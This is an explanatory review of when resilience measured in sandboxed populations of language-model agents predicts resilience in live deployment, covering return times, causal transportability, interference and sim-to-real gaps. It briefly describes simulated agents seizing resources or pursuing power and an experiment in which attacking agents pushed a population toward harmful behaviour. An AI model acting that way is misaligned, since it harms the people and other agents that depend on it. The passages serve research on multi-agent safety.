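# When resilience measured in a sandbox of AI agents predicts resilience in live deployment

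## What a resilience estimate is and what it means for one to transfer

The resilience of a group of interacting AI agents is its capacity to keep working through a disturbance or to return to its usual behaviour afterwards. An agent is a program that uses a large language model to read its situation and choose what to do, and an agent population is a set of agents whose outputs become one another's inputs. Researchers study agent populations in sandboxes, which are closed test environments where the agents' actions have no intended effect on the outside world. A population in live deployment, or production, does work for real users or owners. A resilience estimate is a number that researchers get by disturbing a sandbox population or by watching it fluctuate. People who run live systems need to know when they can rely on that estimate.

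CIVA, the sandbox that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built for *Human Values Matter*, shows what such an experiment involves. It holds 25 agents that run on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and share a small economy. Each round stands for a day. An agent picks one of three factories to work in, exchanges short messages with the agents it can see, and may give resources to another agent or try to seize them. A factory with too few workers produces little, and a crowded one splits its output into small shares, so the agents do best when they coordinate. Each agent starts with about eight units of resources, must consume about one a day, and drops out of the community when it runs out. The researchers rewrote the agents' prompts to strengthen or remove one value at a time, such as concern for the welfare of others, and recorded whether the community grew, held steady or collapsed.

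A live counterpart might be a marketplace where purchasing agents from many companies negotiate. It would probably have far more agents than CIVA. They would run on several models, which their owners would update at different times, and they would handle real money and deal with people. Such deployments are still uncommon. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* reports that most current cases are teams of agents under a single actor, and that mixed systems with many owners are only beginning to emerge.

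The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation in AI, opened its funding programme on June 11, 2026, with up to ten million dollars for research on large systems of interacting agents (*$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*). ARIA is a British government research agency. In the foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, the funders ask for test environments that are "externally valid", by which they mean that researchers can state the deployment conditions under which "simulation-derived conclusions should and should not be trusted". In general, external validity is the extent to which a finding holds outside the setting that produced it. On a companion page, *The Science of Agent Networks*, the funders also ask for models that predict how a population's volatility varies with its size, its diversity and the pattern of links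 between agents.

Funders are asking for these things, which suggests that they don't exist yet. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured the same recovery rate in a sandbox and in its live counterpart. Much of the relevant evidence therefore comes from neighbouring fields or covers only the sandbox or only the live deployment.

### Four quantities that share a name

Whether a resilience estimate transfers depends first on what it estimates. *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (Proverbio, Katz and Giordano, 2025) notes that "resilience" has up to 70 definitions. Four quantities matter for agent populations.

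In *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996), the ecologist C. S. Holling drew the best-known distinction between kinds of resilience. "Engineering resilience" is a system's resistance to disturbance near its steady state and its speed of return afterwards. "Ecological resilience" is the size of the disturbance that the system can absorb before it shifts into a different regime. In his example of African grasslands, wild herds grazed the land in intense bursts, which preserved a mixture of deep-rooted, drought-resistant grasses and more productive but fragile ones. Ranchers replaced the bursts with steady, moderate grazing. The productive grasses took over and output rose, but a drought that the old mixture would have survived could now turn the land to shrub. Holling notes that ecological resilience falls in such cases even though engineering resilience might be great.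 An experimenter who gives a sandbox population only small shocks may likewise record quick recoveries in a system that one large shock would push into a different regime.

CIVA provides an estimate of the absorbable shock. Zhang and colleagues worked out whether the community tended to grow or shrink at each population size. They found a high level at which it settles and a lower tipping level, below which it tends to die out. The gap between the two is the loss the community can absorb, which was 19.0 residents in the unmodified community. When the researchers made about half the agents reject tradition, the gap widened slightly to 21.4. It narrowed to 11.2 when the agents rejected power and to 5.4 when the agents rejected benevolence.

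Critical mass is the smallest percentage of a population that must commit to an alternative to overturn the established behaviour. Its value can depend on which two behaviours compete. Zhang and colleagues observed something close to it when a community's long-run size changed abruptly once roughly 25% of agents lacked benevolence, or once roughly 75% pursued power. These figures are coarse because the researchers varied the shares in steps of 25 percentage points, with three runs at each. The agents also held their values from the start, whereas critical mass, strictly defined, concerns a minority confronting an existing convention.

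Engineers who build teams of agents to answer questions tend to care about something simpler, namely how much performance survives while a disturbance is going on. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, give this a formula. In their set-up, agents answer a question, read their neighbours' answers, revise their own over several rounds and then pool the results. The shock is random failure: in each round, each agent has a probability p of producing a random response. If F(p) is the team's accuracy at error rate p, its resilience is

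R = (1 / F(0)) × ∫ F(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1.

R is the average accuracy across all error rates, divided by the accuracy without errors. The researchers approximated it by testing six error rates from 0 to 1. On a chess task, across 30 randomly generated networks, R generally rose with the number of agents and the number of links between them. A hierarchical network also had a higher R than a centralised one with the same number of agents and links.

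R does not measure recovery, because the disturbance never stops. It also rewards consistent accuracy over high accuracy. Suppose one team's accuracy falls steadily from 90% to 50% as errors increase, while another's stays at 50%. The first team scores 0.78 and the second scores 1, even though the second is never more accurate than the first. A buyer who wants correct answers should also look at F(p).

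None of the four quantities is a property of the population alone. In *From Metaphor to Measurement*, Carpenter, Walker and colleagues (2001) insist that anyone who measures resilience must specify "of what to what", and over what time scale. Their example is a lake that can be either clear or choked with algae. When its sediment holds little phosphorus, the lake returns to clear water from any starting point, so the resilience of the clear state is infinite. When the sediment holds a great deal, that resilience is zero. In between, it is the distance from the clear state to the level at which the lake tips into the algae-choked state. The same lake can have any of these values at different times.

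A resilience estimate depends on the choice of outcome as much as on the conditions. When Zhang and colleagues strengthened their agents' desire for power, the community's cooperation score fell from 0.9 to 0.7, while output per resident rose. Someone who tracked only output would have called the change an improvement. The estimate should also specify the type of shock, because a team that tolerates random failures, as in *ResMAS*, may still be defenceless against a few agents that coordinate on the same wrong answer.

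### From a shrinking deviation to a return time

Speed of return has the most developed mathematics of the four quantities, and the basic version uses only one number, the fraction s of a deviation that remains after each round. Suppose an outcome, such as the share of agents that give correct answers, normally sits at a steady level, and a small shock moves it away by d. The outcome is then off by s × d after one round, s² × d after two rounds, and sᵗ × d after t rounds.

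The number s is called the response slope because, on a graph of the next round's level against the current round's, it is the slope of the curve at the usual level. For agents that pass messages, we can think of s as the average number of new faulty messages that each faulty message causes in the following round. If that number is below one, the fault dies out.

The recovery rate is 1 − s, the fraction of the deviation that disappears each round. Adding up the deviation over all later rounds gives

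d × (1 + s + s² + …) = d / (1 − s).

The total disruption is therefore the same as if the full shock had lasted for 1 / (1 − s) rounds and then vanished. This number of rounds is the return time. With s = 0.90, the return time is 10 rounds, and about 35% of the original shock remains after 10 rounds. About 95% of the shock is gone after three return times.

As s approaches 1, the recovery rate approaches zero and the return time grows without limit. Scientists call this critical slowing down, and it happens because a population near a tipping point has almost no pull back towards its usual state. *Feedback-Coupled Memory Systems* (Grassi, 2026) shows the effect in a mathematical model of agents that respond to incentives from a shared environment, which stores the effects of their earlier actions. As the coupling between agents and environment nears a critical strength, recovery time grows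 without limit and fluctuations widen. Slow recovery is also dangerous in itself, because a second shock may arrive before the system has absorbed the first (*Resilience*, 2026).

Researchers can estimate s without shocking the population, because every population fluctuates slightly on its own. Assume each round's deviation equals s times the previous deviation plus a fresh random disturbance. If we multiply both sides by the previous deviation and average over many rounds, the random term averages to zero, leaving s times the variance. Dividing by the variance shows that s is the correlation between one round's deviation and the next, called the lag-1 autocorrelation. Under the same assumptions, the variance is proportional to 1 / (1 − s²), so it also rises near a threshold. Ecologists use both as warning signals, but in the field the signals do not always appear before a collapse.

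Zhang and colleagues calculated this autocorrelation for the number of residents in CIVA, using runs that did not collapse. It was 0.985 in the unmodified community and 0.958 when about half the agents rejected tradition. If the autocorrelation equals s, the return times are about 67 days (1 / 0.015) and 24 days (1 / 0.042). Rejecting power gave 0.989 and rejecting benevolence gave 0.993, which correspond to about 91 and 143 days.

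The conversion assumes that the community fluctuates around a fixed level, that the same fraction of any deviation survives each day, that new disturbances are independent of old ones, and that the number of residents captures everything relevant about the community's state. There are good reasons to doubt this for CIVA:

- The researchers set runs to last 50 or 100 days, and the average across the whole study was 45.9. A return time of 67 days is longer than a typical run, so it is an extrapolation.
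- The runs in this analysis began with anywhere from 3 to 33 residents. Some of the correlation probably reflects the slow drift from the starting size towards the settled one.
- In the community that rejected tradition, the correlation turned negative at gaps of eight to ten days. A constant slope of 0.958 would have left it at about 0.7. The community evidently overshot its usual level and came back from the other side, which a single slope between 0 and 1 cannot reproduce.

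So there is little reason to trust the figure of 24 days. There is somewhat more reason to trust the order of the four communities, because it matches the order of their absorbable losses: the community that rejects tradition ranks best, followed by the unmodified community, the one that rejects power, and the one that rejects benevolence. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers computed both measures from the same experiments.

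A direct test of resilience is to cause a shock, end it, and watch the recovery. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) describes an experiment in which six attacking agents worked on a population for either 5 or 30 rounds and were then replaced, after which researchers followed the population for 30 more rounds. Over the last five rounds, the population's average behaviour was close to the harmless level that a fitted model had forecast. But the early recovery was faster than forecast, and in a second scenario the length of the attack made more difference than the researchers' tolerance allowed. Even within the sandbox, the model predicted the population's final behaviour better than its path there.

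Memory is one possible reason for such misses. *Memory reshapes stability landscapes* (2026) simulates a system with and without memory of its past. The version with memory recovered later than the one without after a long spell of bad conditions, but sooner after a brief one. Language-model agents usually keep some record of earlier rounds (three days in CIVA), so a slope from short shocks may predict recovery from long ones poorly.

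### Why small errors matter most near a threshold

Suppose the simple model holds exactly and researchers have measured s = 0.90 in a sandbox. The live population differs slightly. For example, each message might reach 21 agents instead of 20, which raises the slope by 5% if faults spread in proportion. The table shows the consequences of errors of different sizes. Its last column assumes that an identical shock hits the population every ten rounds, and gives the deviation eventually reached just after each shock, as a multiple of a single shock.

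| Live slope compared with sandbox | Live slope | Recovery rate | Return time | Build-up under repeated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.900 | 0.100 | 10 rounds | 1.5 |
| 5% higher | 0.945 | 0.055 | 18 rounds | 2.3 |
| 10% higher | 0.990 | 0.010 | 100 rounds | 10.5 |
| 11% higher | 1.000 | 0 | No recovery | Grows with every shock |

An error of 5% nearly doubles the return time, and an error of 10% multiplies it by ten. At about 11%, the population no longer recovers. Far from the threshold, the same errors have little effect. With s = 0.50 in the sandbox, a live slope 10% higher lengthens the return time from 2 rounds to 2.2.

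If the return time in the sandbox is T rounds, recovery fails once the live slope exceeds the sandbox slope by a fraction 1 / (T − 1). For T = 10, this is one ninth. Taking the CIVA figures at face value, the community that rejected tradition could tolerate an increase of 4.4%, and the unmodified community only 1.5%. A sandbox therefore has to be most accurate for the populations whose resilience is most in doubt.

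That accuracy is hard to reach even inside the sandbox. If a population's true slope is 0.90, a single run of 50 rounds estimates it with a standard error of about 0.06. The usual 95% range then runs from 0.78 to slightly above 1, which covers everything from a return time of under five rounds to no recovery. Cutting the standard error to 0.01 would take about 1,900 rounds. Researchers can pool many short runs instead, as Zhang and colleagues did, but pooling does not correct for any difference between the sandbox and the live system.

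### Three claims of transfer

A resilience estimate transfers if the value, ranking or threshold measured in a sandbox also holds in a live deployment. These are three different claims, and they require different amounts of evidence.

The weakest claim, the ranking claim, is that if one design is more resilient than another in the sandbox, it is also more resilient in live deployment. This is enough for a team that has already decided to deploy something and wants to choose between designs, such as a hierarchical and a centralised network.

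The threshold claim is that the live population is on the same side of the tipping point as the sandbox population. This means that small deviations die out live if they die out in the sandbox, and a committed minority of 10% fails to overturn the live population if it fails in the sandbox. A team deciding whether to deploy at all needs this claim to hold, since the better of two designs may still collapse.

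The numerical claim is that the live value matches the sandbox value within a stated margin. An operator deciding, for instance, how many rounds to leave between two disruptive updates would need this claim to hold.

Suppose two designs have sandbox slopes of 0.80 and 0.95, and live conditions raise both by 10%, to 0.88 and 1.045. The ranking still holds. The threshold claim holds for the first design but fails for the second, which no longer recovers. The numerical claim fails for both, as the first design's return time rises from 5 rounds to about 8. A ranking can hold despite errors this large if they affect all designs in much the same way, but it can fail if live conditions raise one design's slope much more than the other's. If the first design relies on agents checking each other's work, and the live models check poorly, its slope might rise by 20%, to 0.96, while the other stays at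 0.95. The order is then reversed, even though both populations still recover. The threshold claim therefore does not imply the ranking claim. It is stronger in that it commits the researcher to a claim about the live system's absolute position, not just a comparison between designs.

The numerical claim also requires the sandbox and the live deployment to share the same unit of time. CIVA measures time in days, with every agent acting in step. Agents in a live marketplace act whenever a message arrives, some of them thousands of times as often as others. Until someone establishes what corresponds to a round in that marketplace, a return time of 24 rounds could mean anywhere from a minute to a month.

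## When a finding about one population holds for another

Anyone who uses a sandbox estimate to predict a live deployment relies on an argument that is usually unstated. The first premise is that the sandbox population recovered from a certain shock at a certain rate. The others are that the same mechanism produces recovery in the live deployment, that the researchers know which differences between the two settings affect recovery and have measured them, and that the sandbox covered the conditions that occur live. The conclusion is that the live population will recover at the sandbox rate, after a correction for the measured differences.

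The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it is hard to show that they are. Statisticians and philosophers have worked out fairly precisely what can go wrong with each premise.

### Correcting for measured differences

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, consider researchers who can run an experiment in one population but can only observe another. Their example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles that estimates the effect of a treatment separately for each age group. New Yorkers are older on average. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, the researchers can predict the result in New York by averaging the age-specific results, using New York's age distribution as the weights:

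P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z), summed over all values of z.

The asterisk marks the target population, here New York. The expression do(x) means that someone sets x, as in an experiment, rather than observing it. P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of outcome y in Los Angeles among people of age z who receive the treatment, and P*(z) is the share of New Yorkers who are that age.

For an agent population, x could be the replacement of a tenth of the agents, y an agent's return to its usual accuracy within 10 rounds, and z the kind of task the agent is working on. Suppose agents recover in time with probability 0.95 on routine tasks and 0.60 on contested ones, where the evidence points both ways. If 80% of the sandbox tasks are routine, the overall probability there is

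0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88.

If only 40% of the live tasks are routine, the prediction for the live deployment is

0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.74.

A team that applied the sandbox figure unchanged would expect 12% of agents to still be off their usual level after ten rounds. The corrected figure is 26%. To correct the figure, the team only has to count live tasks of each kind, which it can do without disturbing the deployment.

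Whether this formula applies depends on where the two populations differ. Pearl and Bareinboim record the differences in a selection diagram. This is an ordinary causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to each of its effects, plus a square node labelled S for each variable whose mechanism might differ between the populations, with an arrow to that variable. In the task example, an S points to the kind of task and none points to recovery. Leaving out the arrow to recovery is a substantial assumption, because it means that agents on the same kind of task recover equally well in both settings. If they might not, the arrow has to be drawn and the formula no longer applies. If an S points to every variable, the experiment contributes nothing to the prediction.

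Pearl and Bareinboim call an effect transportable if data from the first population and observations from the second uniquely determine its value in every model that fits the causal diagram. They stress that researchers cannot determine from statistics alone which diagram is correct. Suppose a Los Angeles trial, whose result is to be applied to New York, recorded language proficiency instead of age, and that proficiency is correlated with age but does not affect the response to treatment. If New Yorkers differ in proficiency because they are older, the result needs correcting. If they are the same age but learn faster, the result holds unchanged and correcting it would introduce an error. The recorded data could look identical in both cases.

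The same mistake is easy to make with agents. Suppose the logs record only whether a task description is long. In the sandbox, 90% of contested tasks and 10% of routine ones have long descriptions, so agents recover with probability 0.71 on long tasks and 0.94 on short ones. The live deployment has the same 80/20 mix of routine and contested tasks, but its ticketing software pads the text, so half of the routine descriptions are long. Long tasks now make up 58% of tasks instead of 26%. Reweighting the sandbox results by length predicts a recovery rate of 0.81, but the true rate is still 0.88, the same as the unadjusted sandbox rate.

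Reweighting also goes wrong if the shock itself changes z, for example if z is the number of messages that agents exchange afterwards. Message volume on an ordinary day would then be the wrong weight, and the researchers would need to know how message volume responds to a shock in the live system. Pearl and Bareinboim show that researchers can sometimes infer this response from observations, but only under further assumptions about what else affects both the shock and message volume.

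### When the mechanism differs

The formula adjusts for how common each condition is. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, points out that this is the shallowest of three levels at which populations can differ. The next level is the parameters, which determine how strongly each condition affects the outcome, and the deepest is the structure of the mechanism, which determines whether one thing affects another at all.

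The worked example shows the difference. There, the probability of recovery equals 0.60 + 0.35 × (share of routine tasks). Reweighting changes the share from 0.8 to 0.4 and keeps the other two numbers from the sandbox. If live agents on routine tasks recover with probability 0.80 rather than 0.95, the 0.35 should be 0.20, and the overall probability of recovery is 0.68 rather than 0.74. Counting live tasks would not reveal this error, because it measures only the share of routine tasks.

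An effect can even change sign from one population to another. In one of Khosrowi's examples, supplementary teaching helps pupils in the experimental population to review what they learned in class. In the target population, pupils who need it are stigmatised by other pupils, and their results suffer. The effect of second opinions among agents might change in the same way. Asking a second agent for an opinion would correct many errors in a sandbox where that agent reads an independent source, but it would make an error look confirmed in a live system where both agents read the same corrupted document.

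The mechanism may also be the same in the sandbox and at launch, then change because of the launch. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls such changes structure-altering interventions in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), his book on extrapolation. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of the book, recounts Steel's example of an irrigation project that allowed farmers in a Malaysian village to grow two rice crops a year. At first, poor labourers and large landowners both gained. But two crops meant that each harvest had to be quick, and landowners found it better to rent combine harvesters than to hire workers. Wages fell, and landowners had less reason to provide the feasts and harvest bonuses that had secured them labour. An accurate study of the first season would soon have been out of date. Economists know a related problem as the Lucas critique. In an agent population, the most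 likely version may be that an owner sees good recovery and cuts the checking that produced it.

### When agents influence one another

So far the calculation has treated each agent as a separate case, like a patient in a drug trial. But agents in a population read each other's outputs, which leads to interference, where what happens to one unit affects the outcome of another. In *Causal Diagrams for Interference*, Ogburn and VanderWeele (2014) distinguish several mechanisms behind it. In direct interference, treating one individual changes another's outcome with no intermediate step. For example, when an agent is replaced, its colleagues lose the reports it used to send. In contagion, one individual's outcome affects the next individual's, as when an agent passes an error it has picked up to a second agent, which passes it to a third. Recovery from a shock depends largely on contagion, because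 contagion sustains a disturbance from round to round.

A small model shows how contagion affects reweighting. Suppose each faulty message reaches one randomly chosen agent. An agent on a routine task responds with 0.6 new faulty messages on average, and an agent on a contested task with 1.1. The response slope is the average of these numbers across the population. With 20% of agents on contested tasks, the slope is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.70, which gives a return time of 3.3 rounds.

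The researchers now look at the two groups separately, as the formula requires. Because faults pass freely between the groups, the number of faults falls by 30% a round in both. Each group therefore has a return time of 3.3 rounds, and any weighted average of the two is also 3.3 rounds.

| Share of agents on contested tasks | Response slope | Actual return time | Prediction from reweighting agents |
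|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (sandbox) | 0.70 | 3.3 rounds | 3.3 rounds |
| 60% | 0.90 | 10 rounds | 3.3 rounds |
| 80% | 1.00 | No recovery | 3.3 rounds |

The researchers measured the right variable and applied the formula correctly, but they would still have missed a collapse. An agent's recovery depends on the mix of tasks across the whole population, and that mix never varied within the sandbox. To learn its effect, they would have to run several populations with different mixes. In the formula, z must describe a population, and P(y | do(x), z) must be estimated by comparing populations.

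Medical statisticians face the same problem with infectious disease. Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2022), in *Extending inferences from a cluster randomized trial to a target population*, note that the usual methods for transferring trial results assume independent individuals and are not valid for trials that randomise whole groups. They wanted to use a trial of influenza vaccination strategies in 818 American nursing homes to produce estimates for all 4,475 eligible homes. They treat each home as one unit, describe it by its own features and those of all its residents, and make no assumptions about how the residents affect each other.

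This is a good template for sandbox research, with each sandbox population taking the place of one nursing home. It requires a lot of data, since a run with 1,000 agents counts as only one observation. Dahabreh and colleagues also assume that the homes do not affect each other. Live agent populations may affect each other, because an agent that negotiates in one marketplace may well work in another. Their method estimates an average over thousands of homes, but an operator usually wants to know about one deployment.

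A description of a population should also include the pattern of links between its members. In *Causal Inference Under Network Interference*, Bhadra and Schweinberger (2025) simulated 1,000 populations of 1,000 units each and treated half the units in each population. Two ordinary units had about a 2% chance of being linked, but each unit also had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a "superstar" linked to nearly every other unit. The populations' average outcomes fell into two separate clusters, with the higher one made up of populations that had at least one treated superstar. The researchers designed treated superstars to be influential, so the direction of the effect was expected, but the simulation shows that a sandbox without a highly connected agent might reveal little about a deployment that has one, such as an orchestrator that hands out work to all the others. Bhadra and Schweinberger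 describe external validity under interference as an open problem.

Du, Li and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt at a solution in *Transportable Causal Effect Estimation across Networks under Interference*. They draw a selection diagram with two S nodes, one for differences in who the units are and one for differences in how they connect. They describe each unit by its own features, its number of links and the average features of its neighbours, and they group the share of treated neighbours into low, medium and high. They then reweight on all of these variables together.

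Du and colleagues tested the method on a field experiment in rural China that invited randomly chosen households to an information session about weather insurance. They used two regions to predict the result in the third, then compared the prediction with the third region's own randomised result. Five of six comparisons agreed within the margin of error. All three predictions of the session's direct effect on insurance take-up were within about one percentage point of the measured effect. Predictions of the spillover from treated friends were much less certain. One was 5.6 points in a region where the measured spillover was about zero. The other two had margins of error so wide that they included zero as well, so their agreement is weak support for the method.

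In further tests on real social networks with partly simulated outcomes, the error in the predicted spillover grew with the structural difference between the two networks (correlation about 0.65). A team can compute that difference before deployment from the two networks alone. But the method is seriously limited for resilience because it requires that a unit's outcome depend on other units' treatments only through the share of its neighbours who were treated. Contagion violates this condition because a fault can spread along a chain to agents with no direct link to its source.

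### Conditions the sandbox never produced

Reweighting can make a rare condition count for more, but it can't show how often agents recover under a condition the sandbox never included. Suppose 10% of live tasks are of a third kind that the sandbox lacked, and the rest split 40/60 as before. The tested kinds contribute 0.9 × 0.74 = 0.67 to the probability of recovery. The untested kind could contribute between 0 and 0.10, so the team can conclude only that the overall probability lies between 0.67 and 0.77.

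A finding can also transfer poorly when conditions common in the target population are rare, rather than absent, in the experiment. Du and colleagues deliberately gave their method a faulty model of the outcome to test whether correct weights would compensate for it, as they should in theory. The weights reduced the average error in the spillover effect only from 1.22 to 0.96, compared with 0.30 for a correct model. Most units in the target network had a high share of treated neighbours, and the source network contained too few such units to represent them.

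The problem grows quickly once z describes whole populations. If researchers describe a population by its size, mix of models, mix of tasks and pattern of links, with three levels of each, there are 81 combinations. Running each combination three times, as in the CIVA experiments, takes 243 runs.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, lists simplifications that make simulations feasible but can hide failures. Agents in a test often have fewer tools than they will have in deployment, so testers may not see them choose the wrong one. The agents also receive tidy, structured inputs. Runs are short, but some behaviour emerges only after agents have had time to adapt to each other.

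Run length alone can determine whether a population appears resilient. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) shows this in a simulation with simple rules and no language models. Ordinary agents adopt whichever of two behaviours has been more common among their neighbours, while a committed minority never changes its behaviour and sometimes swaps places with a neighbour. The aim was to find the critical mass, but in many configurations the minority always won if the simulation ran long enough, so the time it took was more informative. A shorter run would have suggested that the population could resist a minority of that size. A critical mass measured in a 50-round sandbox therefore applies to 50 rounds at best. Even over a longer period, the minority might not win in a live deployment, because someone might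 remove the committed agents first.

### The extrapolator's circle

Each premise requires knowledge of the live deployment. To know that the sandbox resembles the live system in the respects that matter for recovery, researchers seem to need to know already how the live system recovers, in which case they don't need the sandbox. Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle.

Khosrowi argues that reweighting can require evidence that would make it unnecessary. To use the formula, researchers must show that each condition affects the outcome equally strongly in both populations. The most reliable way to check this is to vary the condition and the treatment together in the target population, but that experiment would also measure the treatment's effect there directly.

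Steel replies that researchers can compare the two mechanisms at a few well-chosen stages without knowing the whole of the second one. He calls this comparative process tracing, and his main example concerns aflatoxins, poisons produced by mould. They cause liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice, and nobody could ethically run the experiment on people. Trott relates that researchers instead compared how the three species metabolize the poison. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second phase, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not, so the rat was the better model for humans. Steel recommends comparing late stages that any effect must pass through, because earlier differences should show up there.

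Khosrowi accepts the example but doubts that it helps with most forecasts. In that case, people had already eaten contaminated food and developed liver cancer, so the question was whether the food had caused the cancer. Policymakers usually want to predict the effect of something that nobody has yet done in the target population, so there may be no traces to compare. He concludes that statistical data on the target population will not be enough and that researchers may need qualitative evidence about how that population works.

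Predicting how a live population will recover from a shock it has never had is a forecast of this harder kind, but agents are much easier to examine than people. An owner can copy a live agent, with its prompt, memory and tools, and give the copy any message. A fault spreads only when an agent reads a faulty message and repeats the error, so that is the obvious stage to compare. If copies of live agents repeat errors about as often as sandbox agents do, that supports the claim of a shared mechanism, and the test doesn't disturb the live system. The owner would still need to find out how many agents read each message, which should be in the logs.

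A company that controls all of its agents can test copies of them in the sandbox. In a marketplace with hundreds of owners, no one can copy everyone's agents, so it is harder to know whether a sandbox finding holds for the live population without testing that population directly.

An operator who can record a live population's natural fluctuations for long enough can estimate the response slope from them, and then has little need of a sandbox to predict recovery from small shocks. A sandbox is most useful before launch, when there is nothing to record, and for shocks too large for anyone to cause deliberately, but its predictions are also hardest to check in those cases.

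### Many rules, one recovery curve

One way to check a sandbox is to see whether it reproduces something already observed in the live system. Researchers who build agent-based models (simulations of many individuals following rules) have argued for decades about how much such a match proves. Their main worry is equifinality, which means that different sets of rules can produce the same aggregate behaviour.

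A sandbox built on the wrong recovery rule can match recovery from every small disturbance on record and still badly mispredict recovery from a large one. Suppose that each faulty agent in one population notices its own error with probability 0.10 per round, while each faulty agent in another consults a random colleague with probability 0.10 per round and corrects itself if the colleague is right. After a shock that affects 5% of agents, 10% of the faulty agents recover in the first round in the first population and 9.5% in the second. No realistic amount of live data would distinguish the two. After a shock that affects 80% of agents, the figures are 10% and 2%, because most colleagues are now wrong as well.

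*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that a model can be verified, meaning shown to be true, only if the system it describes is closed, with all its components known. Natural systems are open, so modellers always have to estimate or leave out some inputs. A model may match the observations because two of its errors cancel. Inferring that a model is true because its predictions came true is a logical fallacy (affirming the consequent), so agreement with data can only confirm a model to some degree. A live agent population is also a very open system, because its users and data keep changing.

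This argument rules out certainty, which few operators expect, but it doesn't establish how much confidence a given match deserves. Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta (2007), in *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models*, compared economists' main approaches to validating such models. Some modellers choose rules with empirical support and keep only the parameter values that reproduce well-established regularities. Others first use data to restrict the starting conditions and parameters, then test the output of the remaining versions. A third group builds its models around the detailed history of a single industry. Each approach eliminates some models, but several different ones can remain.

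Ecologists have a more practical answer in pattern-oriented modelling, which Grimm, Revilla and colleagues set out in *Pattern-Oriented Modeling of Agent-Based Complex Systems* (2005). One aggregate curve is easy to match, so they test whether a model reproduces several patterns at once, at different scales, including some that were not used to build it. Each pattern may be weak evidence, but few sets of rules reproduce them all. In a well-known case, Railsback and Harvey (2002) simulated stream trout and compared three rules for how a fish chooses where to feed. The fish could maximise its present growth, its present chance of survival, or its prospects of surviving and growing to maturity. Only the last rule reproduced all six patterns of behaviour drawn from studies of real trout.

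The same approach would separate the two populations above. If agents correct themselves, the speed of recovery does not depend on the size of the shock. If they rely on colleagues, large shocks fade more slowly at first, and agents surrounded by faulty neighbours recover last. Matching the live system on return time, the effect of shock size and the order in which agents recover is a much harder test of a sandbox than matching it on return time alone.

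### Whether language-model agents help

Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed studies that used language models in such simulations in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* They concluded that the models may well make these difficulties worse, even though researchers no longer have to invent rules for their simulated individuals. Many of the studies relied on subjective judgements that the agents' behaviour was believable, and even the more rigorous ones did not adequately show that the simulation matched the system it was supposed to represent. Researchers can read a hand-written rule and switch it off to see what it does, but a language model is opaque, which makes it harder to explain why the simulated population behaved as it did.

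Newer work has not resolved the concern. Shymanski and colleagues call social simulation with language models "an emerging but still unreliable methodology", citing recent assessments that found the agents inconsistent and biased. They chose simple rules for their own model partly so they could remove each mechanism in turn.

These criticisms are mainly about simulations of people, where a language model stands in for a human. In a sandbox for a live agent population, each agent stands in for another agent and can be an exact copy of it. This removes a large part of the equifinality problem, since researchers can run the live agents' rules instead of guessing them. The copy has to be exact, however, and Reid and colleagues advise testing agents as they will be deployed, because a reworded prompt or an added tool in effect creates a different agent.

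The agents' surroundings are harder to copy. Researchers still have to invent the customers, documents, prices and timing of events, and identical agents may recover differently in different surroundings. Reid and colleagues observe that making a simulation more complex can make it look more like a realistic system in general, yet harder to calibrate to one particular deployment. They recommend adding a safety factor to simulated failure rates and moving in stages from simple simulations to realistic sandboxes, then to a limited pilot and finally to full deployment with monitoring. If one stage's results disagree with the previous stage's, the team should find out why before going on. Even a pilot can mislead, because people often supervise it more closely than they will the final system, and they may be catching coordination failures that will go uncaught once supervision is reduced.

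## Moving from simulation to reality in robotics

Roboticists routinely make the kind of comparison between test and reality that is still missing for agent populations. They run a control program in a simulator, run the same program on a physical robot, and see how far the results differ. They call the program a policy, meaning a rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. The difference between the results is the simulation-to-reality gap:

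G = (measure in simulation) − (measure in reality).

If a policy grasps a cup in 90% of simulated attempts and 70% of real ones, G is 20 percentage points. A positive gap means the simulation was too optimistic if higher values are better, as with a recovery rate, and too pessimistic if lower values are better, as with a return time.

### Four sources of the gap

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to agents built on language models. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of step-by-step decision-making. At each step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The world then changes according to its dynamics, and a reward measures how good the result is. A simulator can be wrong about the observations, actions, dynamics or reward.

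*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each source matters for agents that use software tools. It added 22 kinds of disturbance, each based on a bug report or a published study, to 199 tasks in which an agent must pick the right tool and fill in its arguments. The last column of the table gives the typical loss of accuracy across 21 models.

| Source | Example for a robot | Example for a tool-using agent | Loss of accuracy |
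|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Real camera images are noisier than simulated ones | The user makes typos | Under 5 points |
| Actions | Motors respond late or imprecisely | Two tools have the same name | 10 to 20 points |
| Dynamics | The floor is more slippery than in the simulator | A tool call times out | About 30 points |
| Rewards | The simulated score leaves out wear on the robot | A tool's name suggests that it is cheap, but its description lists a higher cost | About 40 points |

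Most of the models were small by the standards of late 2026. Within the range tested, larger models did not reliably lose less.

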